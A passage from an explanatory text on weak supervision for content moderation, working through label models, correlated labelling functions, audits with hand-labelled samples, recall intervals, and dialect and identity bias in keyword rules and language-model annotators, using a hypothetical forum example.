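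All three methods, in their basic forms, assume that the functions are independent within each class. Using them also requires some reason to believe that the functions are better than chance. If every function's accuracy changed from 90% to 10%, the functions would agree as often as before, so their agreement rates alone don't show whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. In the triplet method, this ambiguity appears as the choice between +0.8 and −0.8 as the square root of 0.64.

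The label model also needs a roughly correct prevalence, which FlyingSquid takes from the user. If the forum's moderators kept the same voting rates but assumed a prevalence of 50%, the estimated probability of abuse for a comment with an insult and a polite phrase would rise from 0.16 to 0.63, and the model would label it abusive. A smaller error has less effect. With an assumed prevalence of 5%, the probability for a comment that only the insult list flags would drop from 0.70 to 0.53, and the comment would still be labelled abusive.

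FlyingSquid's equations also assume that each function is equally accurate on both classes. Keyword functions often break this assumption because they can vote for only one class. For example, the forum's insult list and polite-phrase pattern disagree whenever both vote. If abstentions count as 0, the triplet formula gives the insult list a value of 0.22, but the correct value is 0.023. The list votes on only 7.7% of comments, so its value couldn't be above 0.077 even if every vote were right. For functions like these, the moderators would need a label model with separate rates for each class.

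### When functions repeat each other

Suppose a second moderator writes another insult list with the same words, so the two lists vote identically on every comment. A label model that treats them as independent multiplies the odds of abuse by 16.67 twice instead of once. For comments with both an insult and a polite phrase, the odds rise from 0.19 to 3.1, and the probability of abuse rises from 0.16 to 0.76. But the second list adds no information, and 84% of these comments are still harmless. Majority vote also counts the duplicate, which turns a tie into two votes to one for "abusive".

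That example keeps the insult list's rates fixed. If the label model also has to learn the rates, copying can distort them, because the two copies always agree and therefore look highly accurate. Suppose the triplet method is applied to the 90% accurate function from the earlier example, an exact copy of it, and the 80% accurate function. The average products are 1, 0.48 and 0.48, so the formula raises the copied function's estimated accuracy from 90% to 100% and lowers the other function's from 80% to 74%.

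Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme case with ten functions. Five are copies of one another and guess at random, and the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. Fitting the independent model by maximum likelihood gives the copies an estimated accuracy of 100% and the good functions an estimated accuracy no better than chance.

One remedy is to tell the label model which functions are linked. The 2016 version lets users mark two functions as similar, or mark one as correcting the other's mistakes. Snorkel can also search for correlated pairs using only the votes. Ratner and colleagues tried this on all 125 married-couples functions from their one-day course. The combined labels reached an F1 of 56.6%, compared with 50.0% for the best individual's functions. But the pooled set had far more functions, so the gain may not come from modelling correlations alone. On the medical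 papers, including too many correlations eventually made the labels worse.

Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, tested how much harm such modelling can do. They wrote 135 functions for judging film reviews and 85 for telling professors' biographies from teachers', each looking for a single word or a pair of words. Many were linked in obvious ways. For example, a function that looks for "not worth" should overrule one that looks for "worth". The researchers used the true labels, which ordinary users wouldn't have, to find the strongest links, and gave the label model more and more of these links.

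They measured the end classifier by its ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. On the film reviews, modelling the 5 or 15 strongest links raised the AUC by less than half a point. Modelling more than a handful of links lowered it by up to 8 points compared with ignoring them. An automatic search for links also made the classifiers worse.

Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that the functions were already close to independent, so the extra terms added more error than they removed. A more complex model also needs more data to fit. They advise starting without modelling such links and using a small gold-labelled set to compare label models. Exact copies can still cause problems, but the forum's moderators can simply merge the two insult lists into one function instead of modelling the link between them.

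### Ranges that don't depend on independence

A soft label of 0.76 looks equally precise whether it comes from good evidence or from a duplicated function. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check soft labels for groups of items without assuming that the functions are independent.

The method starts with estimates of a few quantities, such as each function's error rate, and a margin of error for each. For any chosen group of items, it then finds the highest and lowest share that could belong to a class under any labelling consistent with these estimates. If the margins are wide enough to contain the true quantities, the ranges for all groups are valid at once, so the user can find a problem in one group and then examine smaller groups within it.

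In the forum example, suppose the moderators know that the polite-phrase pattern mislabels 500 abusive comments in total. Of the 1,275 comments with both an insult and a polite phrase, any that are abusive must be among those 500, so at most 39% can be abusive. The lowest possible share is 0%, because the insult list wrongly flags enough harmless comments that all 1,275 could be harmless. This range is wide, but it contains the correct 16% and rules out the 76% that resulted from counting the insult list twice.

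Álvarez and colleagues describe a similar use for soft labels in general. A developer might treat every label with a probability above 0.9 as correct. If the range for that group were 0.5 to 0.7, the cut-off would let in far too many errors. However, the check depends on the accuracy of the estimated error rates, and if the margins are too narrow, the range can exclude the true value.

### Whether label models beat majority vote

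How much a label model improves on majority vote depends partly on how many votes each item has. Ratner and colleagues point out that a label model has few conflicts to settle when most items have one vote or none. They prove that the largest possible gain in that case shrinks with the square of the number of votes per item, so halving the votes cuts it to a quarter. When items have very many votes, majority vote is nearly always right, provided the functions are independent and better than chance on average. Label models should therefore help most between these extremes.

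The forum is at the sparse end, averaging 0.47 votes per comment. Even with perfectly known rates, the label model and majority vote would lean towards different classes only on the 1,499 ties, about 1,250 of which are harmless. Majority vote would do just as well if the moderators labelled every tie harmless. The label model's remaining advantage would be its soft labels, which separate the comments at 0.70 from those at 0.99.

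The next table shows Ratner and colleagues' results on five real tasks. The third column compares the label model's accuracy with that of majority vote. The last column compares end classifiers trained on the label model's output with those trained on a plain average of the votes, using F1 for the text tasks and ROC AUC for the X-rays.

| Task | Votes per item | Gain in label accuracy (points) | Gain for the end classifier (points) |
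|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal lung X-rays | 2.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Married couples | 1.4 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Pain in patient records | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Chemical reactions | 1.2 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

The gains in label accuracy broadly increase with the number of votes. The comparison somewhat overstates the label model's advantage, because it counts every tie as an error for majority vote. In the last row, chemical reactions, the label model barely improved label accuracy, yet the end classifier gained more than on any other task, probably because the soft labels gave more weight to the examples whose labels were more certain.

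Snorkel can use the votes alone to estimate an upper limit on the label model's gain over majority vote, and use majority vote when that limit is small. In a test on the chemical and disease task, it switched to the label model once there were nine labelling functions.

Fu and colleagues found much larger gains on some tasks. End classifiers trained on FlyingSquid's labels beat those trained on majority-vote labels on all seven text and video tasks. The gain was 30 to 34 points of F1 on the three tasks where positive items made up 12% or less of the data, and 0.5 to 4.0 points on the other four, where positive items made up 32% to 53%. FlyingSquid had the share of positive items as an input and majority vote didn't, which may explain part of this pattern.

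Label models can also do much worse than majority vote. In the same experiments, majority vote reached an F1 of 58.0% at finding television interviews with Bernie Sanders, while a data programming model that treated each video frame separately reached 8.7%. A version that took account of neighbouring frames reached 92.0%.

Later tests on harder text tasks were less favourable to label models. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, introduced BoxWRENCH, a collection of tasks with many classes, classes of uneven size or specialist subjects. They compared four label models on three of its datasets: ChemProt (relations between chemicals and proteins), MASSIVE18 (requests to a voice assistant) and Claude9 (clauses from terms of service, some unfair to users). In each case they trained a classifier on the weak labels, then trained it further on gold labels. The table gives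 accuracy for ChemProt and MASSIVE18. For Claude9 it gives F1 averaged over the nine classes, because more than 90% of the clauses belong to one class.

| Label model | ChemProt, 100 gold labels | MASSIVE18, 127 gold labels | Claude9, 200 gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.5% | 81.1% | 58.2% |
| Dawid-Skene | 61.0% | 79.7% | 57.2% |
| Snorkel | 61.7% | 81.1% | 55.7% |
| FlyingSquid | 60.6% | 75.1% | 35.2% |
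| No weak labels | 50.4% | 75.3% | 34.7% |

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five amounts of gold data per dataset. Majority vote was best or tied for best in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and the researchers judged majority vote and Dawid-Skene the strongest overall. Many gaps between methods were no bigger than the variation between training runs. The extra training on gold labels also hides differences in weak-label quality. With all 1,607 gold labels for ChemProt, every method scored between 81.3% and 82.0%, including the one that used no weak labels.

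FlyingSquid's labels on Claude9 were almost useless, although majority vote got good results from the same functions. The result is too poor to put down to chance. FlyingSquid assumes that each function is equally accurate on every class, which is a bad match for keyword functions that each vote for a single class on a dataset where one class dominates. This mismatch could explain the failure, but the experiment didn't test it.

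Dawid-Skene has a clearer lead, at least for one classifier, in *Characterizing Online Criticism of Partisan News Media Using Weakly Supervised Learning* (Shivaram, Bilgic and colleagues, 2024). The study looked for tweets that criticise a news outlet rather than the people or events in its stories. It used two labelling functions. One looks for phrases such as "fake news" or "worth reading". The other uses the political leaning of the tweet's author, inferred from the accounts they follow and the news they share. If a strongly liberal user mentions a conservative outlet, this function votes "critical", and if the outlet is liberal too, it votes "not critical".

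Their simplest combination kept a label if the functions agreed or only one voted, and dropped the tweet if they conflicted. With two functions, this is majority vote with ties discarded. The table shows the ROC AUC of classifiers trained on the resulting labels.

| Label model | Classifier using text | Classifier using text and user information |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without ties | 81.0% | 79.6% |
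| Data programming | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Dawid-Skene | 84.0% | 81.6% |

Dawid-Skene gained 3 points with the text classifier, while data programming gained almost nothing. Data programming did better than Dawid-Skene with the classifier that also used information about the user. The test set had only 312 tweets, so a difference of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence that one method is better.

Two labelling functions also give a label model only one rate of agreement, which isn't enough to work out their separate accuracies. Shivaram and colleagues' estimates must therefore have depended partly on the label models' built-in assumptions and starting values. Some of the improvement may have come simply from using soft labels.

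## Checking the labels against a hand-labelled sample

The accuracy of a label model's probabilities depends on its assumptions, so the moderators need a separate way to estimate how often the combined labels are wrong. They can label a sample of comments by hand and compare their labels with the combined ones.

Suppose the forum labels each comment by majority vote and counts ties as harmless. For now, comments without a vote also count as harmless. The table compares these labels with the true labels, which the moderators don't know yet.

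| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled abusive | 5,750 | 1,887 | 7,637 |
| The rest | 4,250 | 88,113 | 92,363 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The labels are right for 94% of comments, but their precision is only 75% and their recall 57.5%.

Real keyword filters show the same pattern. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) ran a ten-word filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but its precision was 58% and it found only 33% of the toxic comments. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall.

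### Auditing the forum's labels

The moderators draw two random samples, 400 of the 7,637 comments labelled abusive and 1,000 of the other 92,363. They shuffle the two together and hide the weak labels so that the labels can't influence the person reading the comments.

The 500 comments in the development set won't do for this, because the moderators revised their functions to suit them.

Of the 400 comments labelled abusive, 301 turn out to be abusive. The estimated precision is 301/400, or 75%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* is:

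1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/400) ≈ 0.04

So precision is 75%, plus or minus 4 points.

Of the 1,000 other comments, 46 are abusive. That is 4.6%, plus or minus 1.3 points. To estimate recall, the moderators scale both results up to the whole forum:

abusive comments found = 75.25% of 7,637 ≈ 5,750

abusive comments missed = 4.6% of 92,363 ≈ 4,250

recall = 5,750/(5,750 + 4,250) = 57.5%

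The number missed could be from about 3,050 to 5,450, which puts recall between about 51% and 65%. Allowing for the uncertainty in precision changes the recall limits by less than a percentage point. The range is wide because the estimate is based on only 46 abusive comments, and halving its width would require reading about four times as many comments. At 45 seconds each, the 1,400 comments take 17.5 hours to read, compared with 1,250 hours for the whole forum.

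### Why a simple random sample is wasteful

A simple random sample of 1,400 comments would contain only about 107 that the functions labelled abusive. The margin of error for precision would be 8 percentage points, and the moderators would have to read about 5,200 comments to reduce it to 4. The loss of accuracy is smaller for recall, where a random sample of about 1,900 comments would match the audit's range.

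Random sampling wastes more reading as the content becomes rarer. Wei and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen items a platform must read to estimate prevalence to within a fifth of its true value. It takes 865 items when the prevalence is 10%, 9,508 when it is 1%, and 95,941 when it is 0.1%.

They recommend dividing the unflagged comments into groups before sampling. A rough classifier scores each comment, and the developers split the comments by score into groups of equal size. They read a few from each group, then do most of the remaining reading in the groups where the verdicts vary most. They weight each group's result by the group's size. A poor classifier makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide every label. On the news-site comments, the best version needed about half as much reading as a simple random sample. On six Reddit communities,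 the estimated saving ranged from 15% to 42%, even though the classifier was trained on a different community.

The functions' votes already divide the forum's comments into groups the moderators can use. About 7% of the comments without a vote are abusive, compared with 0.6% of those that have only a polite phrase. If about four fifths of the comments the moderators read were ones without a vote, roughly 800 comments would give as precise an estimate as 1,000 chosen at random from the rest.

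### When a sample finds few missed comments

If the moderators had read only 20 of the unflagged comments, they would have had a 39% chance of finding no abuse, in which case they would have estimated recall at 100%.

In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) studied this problem in searches for legal documents, where a party to a lawsuit may have to show that its search was thorough. In one example, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. If auditors read 100 of the documents it returned and 100 of the 100,000 it didn't, their estimates of recall will average 31%. Webber points out that this bias gives people who check their own work a reason to keep the sample small.

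The usual margin of error is also unreliable when a sample contains few missed items, because it assumes the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. For one team in a legal search competition, it gave a range for recall of 49% to 107%. In simulations of such searches, ranges meant to contain the true recall 95% of the time did so only 86% of the time.

Webber recommends simulating many possible totals of relevant documents in each part of the collection, drawing each one in proportion to how well it fits the sample. Each pair of totals gives a value for recall, and the middle 95% of these values form the range. For the same team, the range became 45% to 93%. In the forum's audit, 46 missed comments are enough for the two methods to agree closely, but Webber's is the better choice for a moderator who found only three or four.

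Webber also tested how to divide the reading between items the search returned and items it didn't. A split of 20% and 80% gave close to the narrowest range for recall in most cases, but it leaves fewer returned items for estimating precision. The forum's split of 29% and 71% is therefore a reasonable compromise.

### Reading off the noise rates

The same audit gives the noise rate of each class. The functions miss about 4,250 of the forum's 10,000 abusive comments, so the abusive class has a noise rate of 42.5% (range 35% to 49%). They wrongly flag about 1,890 of the 90,000 harmless comments, so the harmless class has a noise rate of 2.1% (range 1.7% to 2.5%).

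These rates are easy to confuse with the error rates among comments that share a weak label. About 25% of the "abusive" labels are wrong, but the same mistakes affect only 2.1% of harmless comments, because harmless comments are so numerous. Entering 25% as the noise rate of the harmless class in a training method would overstate it by a factor of 12.

The audit also gives an estimate of prevalence, here 10%, plus or minus 1.2 points. The moderators can pass this estimate to a label model that needs it, such as FlyingSquid. They can also use the audit's error rates in Álvarez and colleagues' method for putting ranges on soft labels.

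All these rates are averages, and they can hide large differences between groups of members or subjects.

### Dropping comments without votes

So far, comments without a vote have counted as harmless, but developers often remove them before training. Snorkel's introductory tutorial recommends this because such items give the classifier nothing to learn from and "tend to hurt performance". Snorkel includes a function for removing them. On the tutorial's task, finding spam among YouTube comments, a classifier trained on the remaining comments was 94.4% accurate, compared with 86.0% for the label model. But about half of those comments were spam, and the labelling functions covered both classes well.

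Removing the comments without a vote from the forum's data leaves 44,082.

| | All comments, no vote counted as harmless | Only comments with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 100,000 | 44,082 |
| Labels that are right | 94% | 95% |
| Comments that are abusive | 10% | 14% |
| Comments labelled abusive | 8% | 17% |
| Noise rate, abusive class | 42.5% | 7% |
| Noise rate, harmless class | 2% | 5% |

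The labels look much better, especially for the abusive class, although the functions haven't found any more abuse than before. If the moderators audited only these comments, they would find that the functions catch 5,750 of 6,200 abusive comments, a recall of 93%. That figure leaves out the other 3,800 abusive comments, which are no longer in the data.

Those 3,800 are also the ones the classifier would learn something new from, because they contain none of the listed insults or threats. Of the 6,200 abusive comments that remain, 6,000 contain at least one. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, make the same point about functions that label reviews by the words "good" and "bad", which produce a training set containing only reviews with one of those words.

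Dropping these comments may still be better than labelling them all harmless, which would add 3,800 wrong labels to the training set. Lang and colleagues found that discarding more items often helps. Keeping only the items whose weak labels agreed with those of similar items improved the end classifier in 61 of 70 comparisons.

The end classifier may still recognise some of the abuse that no function covered. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) identifies this as one of the main reasons weak supervision works, but it may not happen on the forum. To find out, the moderators have to test the classifier on comments from the whole forum, including those without a vote. They should also check whether it flags too many comments, because 17% of its training comments are labelled abusive, while only 10% of the forum's comments are abusive.

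### Testing on the functions' own labels

Developers who compare end classifiers on comments labelled by the functions, to avoid reading a sample themselves, can choose the worse one. Suppose the moderators did this, again counting comments without a vote as harmless. A classifier that copied the functions exactly would get an F1 of 100%. A perfect classifier, which flagged only the 10,000 abusive comments, would get 65%, because the functions' labels treat 4,250 abusive comments as harmless and 1,887 harmless comments as abusive. Tested against correct labels, the perfect classifier would get 100% and the copy 65%.

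Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, measured how much testing a classifier on labels from the same source as its training labels can inflate its score. Vasquez trained models to assign subjects to scientific records from the US Department of Energy, using the subject labels already in the catalogue. For broad subjects, the models reached an F1 of 61% to 64% when tested on other catalogue labels, but at most 37% on 1,000 records that Vasquez had checked by hand. For specific keywords, F1 fell from 54% to 3%.

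The drop for keywords is hard to interpret because the first test scored only a model's 100 highest-ranked keywords, while the second had no limit. The result for broad subjects is more informative, but only Vasquez checked the records, so part of the drop may reflect a different reading of the subject categories. The catalogue labels also didn't come from labelling functions. The study therefore supports the general warning, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be on a forum.

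Without any gold labels, developers can at best find upper and lower limits on a classifier's performance. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) presents a way to do this. The method uses what is known about how the labelling functions' votes relate to the true labels, and how they relate to the classifier's predictions, to find the highest and lowest performance consistent with both.

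Suppose the forum's end classifier agrees with the combined labels on every comment that received a vote, and flags 3,000 of the comments that received none. Even if the moderators know that 3,800 of the comments without a vote are abusive, the new flags could all be right or all be wrong, so recall could be anywhere from 57.5% to 87.5%, and precision from 54% to 82%. The paper reports much tighter limits in many cases, but here the moderators would learn more by reading 200 of the 3,000 new flags.

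### When the hand labels are wrong too

So far we have assumed that the audit's readers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they overlook 10% of the abusive comments and wrongly mark 2% of the harmless ones as abusive. Among the 1,000 unflagged comments, they would find about 41 of the 46 abusive ones but also mark about 19 harmless ones as abusive. Their estimate of recall would drop from 57.5% to 48%, which is below the bottom of the audit's range. A larger sample would narrow the range without correcting this error.

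A second reader helps, but two people often misjudge the same difficult comments. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a method for audits in which an expert reviews only some of the hand-labelled items. A classifier first scores every item, and two people then label a random sample. The expert reviews some of this sample, with a known probability for each item. A statistical model learns to predict the expert's verdict from the classifier's score, the two human labels and other information about the item. For an item the expert has reviewed, the method corrects the prediction as follows:

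corrected label = prediction + (expert's verdict − prediction)/probability of review

Suppose the model predicts a 0.8 probability of abuse for each of four similar comments, and each has a 25% chance of review. The expert reviews one and labels it 0, for harmless. Its corrected label is 0.8 + (0 − 0.8)/0.25 = −2.4, while the other three stay at 0.8. A value of −2.4 is meaningless for a single comment, but the average over all four is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 2.4)/4 = 0, which matches the expert's label. A second correction of the same kind extends the result from the hand-labelled sample to the whole dataset.

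Chew and Williams tested the method on about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowd workers had rated for personal attacks. They wanted to estimate how being logged in relates to making such attacks. One group of crowd workers supplied the reference labels, which also served as the expert's verdicts, and two others acted as the ordinary readers. In each of 200 runs, the readers labelled about 10% of the comments and the "expert" reviewed about a quarter of those, mostly ones where the readers disagreed.

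The odds of a personal attack were about 76% lower for logged-in editors, according to the reference labels. When the researchers treated the readers' labels as correct, they estimated a reduction of about 66%, and the 95% range excluded the reference value in every run. Using only the comments the expert had reviewed removed nearly all the bias, as did the new method. The new method's typical error was about 15% smaller than with the reviewed comments alone because it also used the unreviewed ones.

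The forum couldn't copy this design in full, because Chew and Williams suggest hand-labelling 10% to 20% of the items. That would mean at least 10,000 comments, each read twice, and the forum's audit covers only 1.4%. But the moderators can adopt one part of the advice with little extra work. A third moderator should review most of the comments on which the first two disagree, plus a random share of those on which they agree, since reviewing only disagreements would miss any mistake that both readers made. The moderators also need to record each comment's chance of review so that they can weight the results correctly. Weighting won't correct the results if the third moderator misunderstands the forum's rules, because the method treats that person's verdicts as the truth.

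## Groups and subjects that the functions mislabel

The forum's labels could be much worse for one small group than for everyone else, and the audit's overall figures of 75% precision and 57.5% recall would barely show it.

Suppose 4,000 of the forum's 100,000 comments are in a section for gay and transgender members. One comment in ten is abusive there too. The full insult list includes "queer", which these members often use about themselves, and many of the attacks on them use hints instead of insults.

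| | This section | Rest of the forum | Whole forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Abusive comments labelled abusive | 160 | 5,590 | 5,750 |
| Harmless comments | 3,600 | 86,400 | 90,000 |
| Harmless comments labelled abusive | 360 | 1,527 | 1,887 |
| Precision | 31% | 79% | 75% |
| Recall | 40% | 58% | 57.5% |

The functions wrongly flag 10% of the harmless comments in this section of the forum, compared with 1.8% elsewhere, and they also miss more of the abuse. But leaving the section out would raise the forum's overall precision by only 3 percentage points.

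### Harmless look-alikes and coded abuse

Keyword rules do badly when harmless and hateful comments share the same words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston measured this in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) using HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. The set includes the harmless sentence "We fought hard for queer rights" and the hateful sentence "That's only natural for a queer like you." Other harmless sentences mention a group neutrally or quote hateful remarks to object to them.

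An English keyword list flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences but only 39.3% of the sentences that express hate without a slur, a swear word or an open insult, so it did worse than guessing. It caught the hateful ones mainly through words like "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms. A longer list that included very common words caught 54.3% of the hateful sentences but flagged 70.2% of the harmless ones.

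These rates would be lower on ordinary comments, because experts wrote the test sentences to be difficult. Sabadin and colleagues run or advise a company that develops an alternative to keyword matching, though the sentences and the list are public.

Adding words to a keyword list can't fix coded abuse for long, because people keep inventing new codes. In *DeL-haTE*, Melton, Bagavathi and Krishnan (2020) trained a hate-speech classifier using lists of hateful, offensive and positive words. For a post with no listed words, their rule allows any probability of hate from 0 to 1, so the classifier learns nothing from the post. The classifier still found 67% of the hateful posts in a hand-labelled sample from the social network Gab.

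### Bias in human labels and bias in rules

Much of the evidence on dialect concerns human labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators of several widely used datasets tended to give higher toxicity ratings to text with markers of African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Models trained on these ratings were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found bias in the same direction in all five.

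According to Sabadin and colleagues, Maarten Sap's group found in 2022 that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Gold labels can therefore contain the bias that the forum's moderators are trying to find. But annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in African American English.

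The clearest evidence for rules comes from C4, a web text collection whose makers removed every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this filter removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. In a sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

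The dialect figures measure how often the list removed each kind of document, but not how often it was wrong to do so. They are also uncertain because they depend on a program that guesses dialect from wording. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check C4 documents that the same program had classified as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents to which the program gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names. Even so, the filtering made every dialect feature that Deas and colleagues tracked less common, which supports the view that the list affects the dialect itself.

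### Bias in labels from language models

Replacing the keyword list with a language model would solve part of the problem. Sabadin and colleagues ran the same English test on Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model trained to spot unsafe text. It missed 8.6% of the hateful sentences without marked words, compared with 60.7% for the keyword list, but it still flagged 26.2% of the harmless sentences. Another model, PolyGuard, missed 0.7% of those hateful sentences and flagged 60.7% of the harmless ones. The developers of both models trained them to judge requests to chatbots, which is a somewhat different task from detecting hate speech on a forum.

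Dialect also affects these labels. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English, keeping the meaning the same. Of 19 language models, 18 were more likely to call the African American English version toxic, by an average of 9 percentage points across all 19. All 19 were also more likely to call it angry. Since every model judged the same 20 pairs, a quirk in their wording could have affected all the results.

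An ordinary accuracy check would probably miss a bias of this size. If 5% of the forum's comments were in the dialect and a model mislabelled an extra 9% of them, its overall error rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. Törnberg notes that models rarely mention the dialect when asked to explain their labels, so reading their explanations wouldn't help much.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that every model they tested associated German dialect speakers with negative adjectives. Describing the speakers openly as dialect speakers made the bias stronger. Human annotators showed the opposite effect, although on a different task. The forum's moderators therefore shouldn't assume that adding "this comment is in dialect" to a prompt will make a model fairer. They could test the prompt on matched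 pairs like Törnberg's. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) describes a similar test that keeps the text the same and changes only the identity the prompt gives the model, such as "Female" or "Male".

### Why a function can be worse for one group

Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, offer a mathematical model of how this happens. They give each labelling function a centre, which is the kind of item it labels best. The function's accuracy falls as items get further from the centre, with distance measured between numerical descriptions of the items. For a function that always votes, the model gives:

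probability of a correct vote = 1 / (1 + e^(−2θ/(1 + *d*)))

Here *d* is the distance from the centre, and θ sets the function's maximum accuracy. With θ = 1.5, the function is right 95% of the time at the centre, 82% at a distance of 1, 65% at 4, and 57% at 9.

Suppose a bank uses credit scores to label loan applicants as safe or risky. Immigrants have often had less time to build a credit history, so their scores are less like those the rule works well for. The rule will therefore label them less accurately, even if they are just as likely to repay.

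Shin and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true labels are fair, meaning that belonging to a group doesn't change an item's true label. It shows that as one group's items move further from the centre, 2θ/(1 + *d*) approaches zero and the function's accuracy on that group falls towards 50%, or chance, while its accuracy on the other group doesn't change.

The theorem as written requires only that the group's average distance grow without limit. That isn't quite enough, because a few extremely distant items could raise the average while the function stayed accurate on all the others. The conclusion holds if nearly all the items move away, as in the paper's example.

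Real functions can also do worse than the theorem's limit. In this model, accuracy never falls below 50%, but only 31% of the "abusive" labels in the forum's section for gay and transgender members are right. A rule that treats a reclaimed slur as abuse is wrong every time someone uses the word in a friendly way, so it can do worse than guessing.

To check the model, Shin and colleagues wrote labelling functions that predict income from census records. The functions' accuracy fell with distance, as expected. One function was right 90% to 100% of the time in one group and 60% to 70% of the time in the other.

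### What happened to the trained classifiers

Shin and colleagues then tested how such bias affects a classifier. They used Snorkel's label model to combine the functions' votes into labels, and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of the text, on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on the true labels.

Two of their six datasets contain online comments. In CivilComments, they compared comments about Black people with all others. In HateXplain, which comes from Twitter and Gab, they compared posts that target a race with the rest. Both groupings depend on what a comment is about, not on who wrote it.

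The table also includes the results of a repair explained below. The last two columns show the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

| Dataset and training labels | Accuracy | F1 | Gap in share flagged | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, true labels | 89.3% | 25.1% | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| CivilComments, weak labels | 85.4% | 22.3% | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| CivilComments, repaired weak labels | 88.2% | 4.7% | 2.8 | 2.6 |
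| HateXplain, true labels | 69.8% | 75.5% | 23.8 | 12.1 |
| HateXplain, weak labels | 58.4% | 59.0% | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| HateXplain, repaired weak labels | 61.2% | 68.7% | 7.2 | 3.7 |

On CivilComments, weak labels raised the gap between the groups in the share of comments flagged from 8 to 56 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 4 points. Most of the gap comes from one of the seven labelling functions, a list of words about race that includes "black". This list alone had a gap of 63 points, while none of the other six functions exceeded 5.5.

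On HateXplain the gap was smaller with weak labels than with true ones, but the classifier wasn't fairer in any useful sense. The gap in recall rose slightly, and accuracy fell by 11 points. A classifier that flagged posts at random would have had no gap. The seven word lists also did so badly on HateXplain that Shin and colleagues added five existing toxicity classifiers as labelling functions, each with a gap of 15 to 19 points.

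The gap in the share of comments flagged is a poor measure of error. According to the human labels in CivilComments, about 32% of comments about Black people are toxic, compared with 11% of the others, so a classifier that matched those labels perfectly would have a gap of 21 points. The gap in recall is more informative, and it also rose, from 9 points to 55.

### Borrowing votes from the better-served group

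Shin and colleagues' repair changes the functions' votes before the label model combines them, and it needs no gold labels. It first uses the triplet method to estimate each function's accuracy in each group. If a function is clearly less accurate in one group, the repair matches each item in that group with a similar item from the group where the function is more accurate, then replaces the function's vote on the original item with its vote on the matched one.

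Similar items may be hard to find if the groups write differently. Two of the three versions of the repair therefore start by shifting the numerical descriptions of one group's items so that, as a set, they resemble the other group's. They do this with optimal transport, which keeps the total movement as small as possible.

For example, a harmless comment about a Black politician might be matched with a similar comment about another politician. The race list wouldn't flag the second comment, so the first would no longer count as toxic. The table shows the version with the smallest gaps on both datasets. That version also improved accuracy and F1 on HateXplain.

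On CivilComments, the gap between the two groups in the share of comments flagged fell to 2.8 points, but F1 also fell, from 22.3% to 4.7%. About 10% of the comments are toxic, so these figures imply that recall fell from about a fifth to about 3%. The classifier treated the two groups almost equally because it found hardly any toxic comments in either. Its accuracy rose only because a classifier that flags almost nothing is right about 90% of the time on this dataset.

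Shin and colleagues blame the rarity of toxic comments. The matching may also have contributed, because it works best when matched comments have the same true label. Toxic comments are about three times as common in one group as in the other, so some were probably matched with harmless comments and given their votes.

The repair can also make bias worse. On the census records, one version widened the gap between groups in the share flagged from 47.5 to 89.3 percentage points and cut accuracy from 71.7% to 56.0%. The moderators would need gold labels to notice either kind of failure.

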